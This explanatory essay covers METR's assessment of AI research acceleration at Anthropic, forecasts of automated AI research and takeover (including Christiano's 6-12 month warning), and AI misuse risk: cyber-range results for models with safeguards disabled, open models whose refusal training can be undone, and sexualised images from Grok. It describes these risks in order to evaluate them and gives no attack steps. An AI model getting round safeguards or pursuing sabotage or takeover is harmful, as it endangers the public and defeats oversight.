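METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence on whether research has sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

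METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also notes that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

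METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

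The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to later scores. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the two rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. The second is about 1.9 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about benchmark difficulty. Other reasonable assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or perhaps Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

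Unreleased models make a lasting speedup more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the old rate then resumed. The scores Anthropic published in December also fit a faster rate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 140.5 in February 2025, growth of 15 points a year would have led to about 166 in November 2026, while switching to 29 points a year in October 2025 would have led to about 182. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and the unreleased November model scored 186.3. This is only a consistency check, since much of the data is the same.

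After also considering the redacted evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is less certain about AI's contribution, guessing that it accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of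 life" suggesting this could happen soon.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic's figures for its own use of AI are much larger than METR's estimate of the company's progress. Infobae, citing the company's securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its research and development that Claude was leading at 26% for August, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

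| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of code | Who wrote the code | Who chose what to build, and whether it worked |
| Over 45 times as much code | Volume per engineer | Usefulness and length |
| 26% of research and development | Work led by Claude under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | How much the work contributed to better models |
| 12 times faster | Employees' impressions of their own speed | Waiting for experiments, and ideas that fail |
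| 1.9 times the earlier rate | Growth in benchmark scores | Work that is hard to specify or grade |

These figures can all be right, because a team can produce 45 times as much code and still wait for the same training runs. Much of the extra code may also go into experiments that would not have been worth an engineer's time before.

The poll is the weakest of these measures. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR's first trial found that developers could believe AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's earlier surveys drew similar criticism. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's sample size and framing, and to Anthropic counting a missing answer as a negative one. After a later survey suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic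 employees 4x more productive* asked how the question had been worded and how long people had spent answering it.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic set a threshold for automated research in its July 2026 policy. A model can cross it in two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires two things:

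1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

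"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so the effective scale of training becomes nine times larger. At twice the rate, it would become 81 times larger in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not normally be enough to double the rate of progress.

Past the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for sabotage and other problems, and regularly test its models' behaviour. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong case that using or stealing its models would not make even a team backed by a leading state, or a malicious employee with full access, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic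 does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

In August the company said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report the company gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later, a delay equivalent to more than seven months of ordinary progress if research was moving at twice the usual pace.

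That same week, Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has, because METR found roughly doubled progress and attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. (She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

The second condition seems to be met, since it requires only that a large role for AI be plausible. The first is about as likely to be met as not, based on the public numbers. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is just under two, and its interval extends well below that. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period. But the threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and the estimates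 have been rising. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's recent model reports to about 1.7 in another and 1.9 in METR's assessment.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra points out that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. In Anthropic's example of an 81-fold year, growth in computing power still supplies a factor of three, so algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years. With Ho and colleagues' estimates of each input's contribution, the required speedup is 2.8 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

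Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour $L$ and experimental computing power $K$ are equally important, research effort is

$$E=\sqrt{L\times K}$$

With $K$ growing no faster than before, making $E$ two to three times as large requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the current boost at about ten times. She compares it to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve.

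The estimate is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but both numbers are uncertain. If the exponent on labour were one third instead of one half, the range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27. If the exponent were two thirds, the range would be about 3 to 5.

### Davidson's three links

Whether the acceleration reinforces itself depends on a feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models.

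If an initial gain in capability leads, through all three links, to a further gain 0.6 times as large, the next gain is 0.36 times the first. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to $1/(1-0.6)=2.5$ times the first. If the factor is 1.2, each gain is larger than the last and the loop accelerates until something changes. Davidson asks whether the loop would accelerate with computing power held fixed, which is the usual test for an intelligence explosion.

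Davidson thinks the link from AI capability to research labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capability index came with a large rise in how much research work AI could do. There is also public evidence that AI can do more than write code. Anthropic describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. However, reproducing a known result is easier than choosing a good new experiment.

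**From labour to effort.** Davidson rejects the view that extra labour achieves little without extra computing power for experiments, because progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become the bottleneck later. The value of some algorithms may also be visible only in very large training runs, which more labour cannot replace. METR foresaw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

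**From effort to capability.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example when developers learned to use reinforcement learning, so a given amount of effort now seems to achieve a little more than he had thought. If AI contributed less labour than METR guesses, this link must be stronger to explain the faster progress. But the evidence against a computing bottleneck would then be weaker, because it depends on labour having grown so much.

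Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is, and he is unsure whether one will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which he considers more than society can handle.

### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now expects the transition soon. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They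 estimate how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, three doublings raise this value from 0.5 to 4, so the engineers work five times as fast.

Three months later, the group brought its forecast forward because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group calculates that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts progress five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

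| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | before METR's assessment | Full automation of AI research | just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| All authors of the AI Futures Project's update | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |

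Clark gave his forecast in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) and called it reluctant. Redwood Research had nearly doubled its probability from about 15% because agents had become very good at large, easily checked software tasks. The forecasts use different definitions, so some of the gaps between these numbers don't reflect disagreement.

Some reactions to METR's assessment were more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Another forecaster, Benjamin Todd, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of work led by Claude and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027. Those figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's models and cover a period in which the share rose from almost nothing, so the extrapolation is weak evidence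 of how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

Several of these forecasts moved in response to the same assessment, so they are not independent. Forecasters have overreacted to a single striking result before, as Cotra probably did in March 2026. But some forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

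### The sceptics' case

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses that law to object that a forecast of explosive progress assumes no slow task will remain to hold back the rest. Experiments are the most likely such task. In the earlier table, if waiting for them takes 25% of research time and AI can't shorten it, research can never become more than four times faster. AI could shorten the wait by designing smaller experiments or making them run more efficiently, but some questions may require a large training run. A fourfold limit would also be consistent with what METR found, so a doubling of progress is weak evidence about how much further it can accelerate.

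Models' poor judgement would also limit how much they speed up research. Agents can run more experiments than people can, but someone has to decide which are worth running, and Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Models also look less impressive in everyday use than on benchmarks, as OpenAI's task records and Naam's comparison show. METR's estimate of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks and may not hold for open-ended research. Still, the loop doesn't need models with good judgement about everything, because training runs yield measurable results, which make much of AI research easier to check than most work.

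The acceleration may also have causes other than AI labour. Reasoning models drove the earlier speed-up that Epoch AI found, and people could have invented them without help from AI. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* attributed progress in 2025 mainly to fierce competition between companies. METR's guess of 80% already allows for such causes, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic's own staff disagree about AI's share.

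Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors accelerate. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on an evaluator whose future access depends on the companies it assesses. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the evidence, which would allow a second opinion without making the evidence public.

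The next year of scores will provide a partial test that does not depend on the redacted evidence. If the speed-up was a temporary gain from new techniques, growth in AECI should fall back towards 15 points a year, which would take Anthropic's best model from 186 in November 2026 to about 201 a year later. At the current 29 points a year, the score would reach about 215, and it should go higher if better models are speeding up the research that produces their successors. Many of the index's benchmarks are close to saturation, so Anthropic will have to add harder ones for this comparison to work.

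## Judging misuse risk from coding and image models

Better coding models could lead to harm by speeding up AI research or, more directly, by helping people attack computers. People can also misuse image models. A benchmark score alone can't measure these misuse risks. An evaluator also has to ask how much the model adds to what a given attacker could already do, who can get access to it, how soon an open model will offer the same ability, and how well defences keep pace.

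### Turning a capability into an estimate of harm

A simple formula connects these questions:

$$S=A\times n\times p\times(1-d)$$

$S$ is the number of successful attacks in a year, $A$ is the number of attackers, and $n$ is the number of attempts each attacker makes. An attempt would succeed against an undefended target with probability $p$, and defences stop a share $d$ of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The misuse risk from a new model is $S$ with the model minus $S$ without it, multiplied by the average harm per successful attack.

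Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts would succeed without defences, and defences stop 60% of those. That gives 200 successful attacks a year. A new model then doubles the success rate to 10% and makes attempts cheap enough that each attacker makes 50 a year. If every attacker has the model, the total rises to 2,000, and the increase in attempts contributes more to the rise than the higher success rate. If only 100 of the attackers can get the model, the total is 380. If they all have it but defences improve enough to stop 90%, the total is 500.

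Nobody knows the real values well, so the formula is more useful for working out which factor a piece of evidence bears on than for calculating a result. A capability test informs $p$ and, if it records costs, $n$. It provides almost no information about $d$ unless somebody is defending the target. Access rules and open models change $A$.

### Why skill at repair carries over to attack

To fix a bug, a programmer has to work out what the program should do, find a case where it does something else, and trace the cause through the code. A security flaw is a bug that an outsider can exploit, so finding one takes much the same work. An attempt to break into a test system also has a clear result, success or failure, which developers can use to train models, as they do with unit tests.

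The Decoder reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the hacking ability of recent models as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period. The similar rates fit AISI's view, although some agreement is expected because the two series cover many of the same models. Still, a developer evidently can't improve a coding model much without also making it better at attacking software.

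### What the newest models add

AISI measures cyber skill partly with narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. It sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. "Practitioner" tasks call for 3 to 10 years in cybersecurity and "expert" tasks for more than 10. In the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the advanced practitioner tasks and 71.4% of the expert ones. Such a model gives an amateur who can direct it skills that would otherwise take years to learn, while it mostly helps an expert work faster and do more.

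AISI measures time horizons at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. By the time of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the method had nearly stopped working, because Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Even the horizons measured with the limit are uncertain, since AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

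The second method uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. These networks were small and poorly defended, and their designers built in a route for the attacker.

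AISI made its next ranges harder, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of solving all 12, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very reliable on this network.

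It's less clear how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra could hack a real network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The disabled safeguards affect who can use the ability, so they don't weaken the evidence that it exists. The head start weakens that evidence somewhat. The lack of a security team matters most, because a real attacker has to avoid being noticed and the test didn't penalize conspicuous activity.

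The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. At that price, an attacker who fails can try again or move on to the next target, so the model raises $n$ as well as $p$.

### Thresholds and access

Developers use results like these to decide who may use a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. Zero Energy results are good evidence about whether a model reaches High, but they can't settle whether it reaches Critical, because a simulation without defenders is an easier target than a protected power grid or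 bank.

Anthropic has dealt with the same problem by selling one model under two names. According to its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the general public would get Fable 5, with safeguards that pass queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

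Fable and Mythos should therefore get nearly the same score on a coding benchmark but pose different risks. Estimating Fable's misuse risk also requires measuring how often a determined user can get past its safeguards. AISI's tests with safeguards switched off set an upper limit on what that user would gain.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because tracing an attack and carrying one out involve similar requests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because safeguards on the leading US models blocked the work.

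### How soon open models catch up

Access rules work only while nobody can get the same ability elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer can't monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw the model. Users can also often undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests.

In October 2026, Epoch AI compared open and closed models on a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This placement is the basis for Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

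This estimate counts back from October, so it measures the age of the ability that an attacker could download then. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, only four to five months after the closed models it roughly matched, and that shorter gap is closer to the warning that defenders get. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared release dates and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The gap was smaller on narrow tasks than on cyber ranges, which also require a model to keep to a plan over many steps.

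An average lag can hide a larger gap in the most dangerous skills. That month, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

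Its successor narrowed that difference within months. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and Moonshot published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra dates from September, so if the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model will match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't show whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made that spring. The Kimi result suggests they largely have.

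Open models can also be cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro also made the least progress.

### Whether defences keep pace

Defenders use the same models, and can search their own code for flaws and repair them before an attacker looks. For a few months, they may also have a better model than most attackers. How much this helps depends on how quickly repairs reach the computers that need them.

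Suppose organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. If there is a six-month lag before attackers get an open model that can find the flaw, an eighth of the systems will still be vulnerable at that point. With a four-month lag, a quarter will be, so losing two months of warning doubles the number of exposed systems. Hospitals and factories with old equipment may fix their systems much more slowly.

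Publishing a security fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A week's delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users used to be fairly safe, because few people could reconstruct the flaw in that time. The experiment suggests that developers now need to ship fixes almost as soon as they publish them.

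Governments have reacted mainly by telling organisations to prepare. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that limiting access can no longer keep the ability from malicious users. Constantin reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

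### What image models add for an abuser

Sexual images made without consent, fraud and political deception use the same tools, but they depend on quality in different ways.

A fake sexual image can hurt the person it shows even if everyone knows it's fake. It needs a recognisable face and a plausible body, and image models have been able to produce both for years. Even earlier, people with enough skill and time could make these images with editing software. AI lets people without that skill or time make one of a classmate or colleague in seconds.

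The clearest case of misuse began in late December 2025, when users of X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. The count covers all sexualised images, not just confirmed cases of abuse, but the scale was clearly large. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and, a few days later, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

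OpenAI's and Google's image models led the arena ratings at the time, ahead of Grok's, but neither company's chatbot caused anything comparable. Grok was free, it worked inside a social network full of other people's photographs, and its safeguards didn't block the requests.

Better models have mattered more for other kinds of misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Realistic video had only recently become easy to generate. The count depends partly on where the charity's analysts look, but more searching can't explain most of an increase that large.

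Fraud has a similar history. AppZen, a company that checks business expenses, told the *Financial Times* that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, up from none a year before. A fake receipt needs legible text and a total that the user can choose, and image models were bad at both until GPT-4o's image generator was released in March 2025. The timing of the increase is more informative than the 14% figure, which is weak evidence for how common such receipts are overall because AppZen sells fraud detection and its customers aren't a representative sample.

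The evidence of harm is weaker for political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from that year's elections around the world. Half had no deceptive intent, such as a campaign translating a candidate's speech, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Generating more material also doesn't by itself bring an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, and none got above the second-lowest level on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads.

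This evidence predates image models that can imitate a screenshot or a printed document, and the five campaigns relied heavily on text. A developer also reports only the campaigns it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. The evidence is still a good reason not to infer political influence from image quality, because a campaign that fails for lack of followers will usually fail with better pictures too.

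### Can people tell the difference?

Experiments on whether people can recognise AI images have produced very different results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort pictures into real and AI-generated, and they were right 54% of the time. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) set a similar task for 1,664 people, who averaged 85%. In a 2025 quiz run by Microsoft researchers, participants' accuracy was between the two.

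| Experiment | People | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 | 120 difficult cases, with AI images from Midjourney | 54% |
| Microsoft's quiz | about 12,500 | A mix of subjects and image models | 62% |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 1,664 | 210 portraits, with AI images from GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |

The choice of pictures probably explains most of the difference. Pavão deliberately chose AI images that were hard to recognise. The portrait study used a pool of 70 real and 140 AI portraits, and if its trials had the same mix, a person who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%. GPT-4o's yellow tint may also have made some of its pictures easier to recognise. So 54% is the better guide to how well people spot deliberate fakes, and 85% to how well they spot unselected, unedited output from a popular model.

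Participants in these experiments also knew that some of the pictures were fake. People scrolling through a news feed usually aren't looking for fakes, so they may do worse. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which is about evidence in court, cites a large cross-country study by Frank and colleagues in which people often did no better than chance at telling AI-made images, audio and text from human work, and tended to mistake the AI-made material for human work.

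Practice alone helped little in Pavão's experiment, but instruction can help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested analysts before and after a course, and they improved. Half saw one set of pictures first and half saw the other, so an easier second set can't explain the improvement. But the analysts had unlimited time for each picture, while Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds on average. Few people outside such jobs will take a course or study every picture they see.

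### Detectors and provenance marks

Software can do better than people on familiar material. The Microsoft researchers reported over 95% accuracy for a detector they were developing. But accuracy often falls on new fakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that were circulating on social media and ran leading open-source detectors on them. For images, the detectors' AUC was 45% lower than on older academic test sets. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real picture, so 0.5 is guessing, and a 45% fall would take even a perfect detector down to 0.55. This is the same problem as evaluator drift, made harder because some of the people making fakes are trying to defeat the detector.

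Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 pictures is fake and a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 16% of the flagged pictures are fake. At the 85% accuracy of the portrait study, the figure would be 5%. People can use such a detector to choose which pictures to check themselves, but a newspaper or court shouldn't rely on it alone.

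Provenance marks instead label pictures when they are made. One kind, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of a picture's origin to the file. The record is hard to forge, but screenshots don't copy it and many websites strip it out. The other kind is a watermark hidden in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID, which can survive some cropping and compression. Either mark is strong evidence that a picture came from a particular tool. A picture with no mark may still be AI-generated, because open models needn't add one and their users can remove the code that does.

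Platforms also have to show the marks to their users. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Even if more platforms displayed the marks, they would mostly catch people who use mainstream tools and don't try to hide their use of AI.

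### Why the two risks follow different measures

The harm from generated images rises steeply once they are good enough for a particular misuse, then levels off. Fake receipts, for example, became a problem when models could spell words correctly in images. A model that spells slightly better, or can draw exactly 35 objects, is barely more useful to a fraudster. Beyond that point, the harm depends on how much an image costs, who can make it and whether anything stops them.

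The lag of open image models matters little for misuse because abusers can already download a model that is good enough. Open models do far worse than closed ones on GenOlympiad, which includes molecules and perspective drawings, but the open FLUX.2 nearly matched the closed Nano Banana Pro on descriptions of ordinary photographs. A developer's safeguards therefore work mainly by making misuse take more effort. Grok's case suggests that this effort deters many people, since those who could have installed an open model and made abusive images privately had mostly not done so.

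Developers' capability thresholds aren't designed for harms like image-based harassment. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An image model could stay far below every threshold and still be the easiest way to harass somebody. Monitoring image misuse requires other measures, such as how often a model refuses abusive requests, what share of users make them, and how many victims report abuse.

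How capable a model must be to help in a cyberattack depends on what the other side has. Defenders remove the flaws that existing models can find, so a new model is useful for finding the flaws that older ones missed. Defenders with this year's model have a real advantage over attackers with last year's, but if both have this year's, the outcome depends on who acts faster. A modest improvement can therefore greatly help whoever gets it first, so frontier scores and the open-model lag are much more informative about the risk of cyberattacks than about the risk of image misuse.

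Frontier scores also capture only part of the misuse risk in cybersecurity. Many break-ins use stolen passwords or flaws that the victim should have repaired years ago, and a mediocre model is enough for those. Cost and access matter more for these attacks, as they do with images.

### Are the risks overstated?

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October 2026 that people had exaggerated the danger from open models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some commentators warned of disaster if criminals obtained it. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had since matched Mythos's April abilities, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden change.

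Later that month, a run of critical vulnerabilities emerged in widely used software and reported hacks increased, in what security workers called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" may be the wrong word for what is coming. He points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. For example, an attack through a browser also requires somebody to visit the attacker's website.

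A month without disaster was weak evidence, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims need time to notice an attack. A surge in disclosed flaws is also ambiguous, since it can come from defenders searching hard and repairing what they find, which would eventually raise $d$ in the formula. Counting successful break-ins would give better evidence, especially those that used a flaw within days of its repair becoming public. The warnings were right if that number rises each time an open model reaches a new level, and Lambert was right if disclosures rise but break-ins don't.

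The case that image risks are overstated is strongest for politics. Fakes have long been easy to make, and people mostly share claims that suit what they already believe, whatever the quality of the picture. However, a rare success, such as a convincing fake the night before a close vote, could do harm that averages might not show. Politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake when fakes become common. Both worries are reasonable, but little harm of either kind has been measured so far.

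Evidence that people are hard to fool isn't a reason to worry less about sexual images, because their harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Such images have already harmed many people. A single score for all image misuse would probably overstate the risk to elections and understate the risk to the people pictured.
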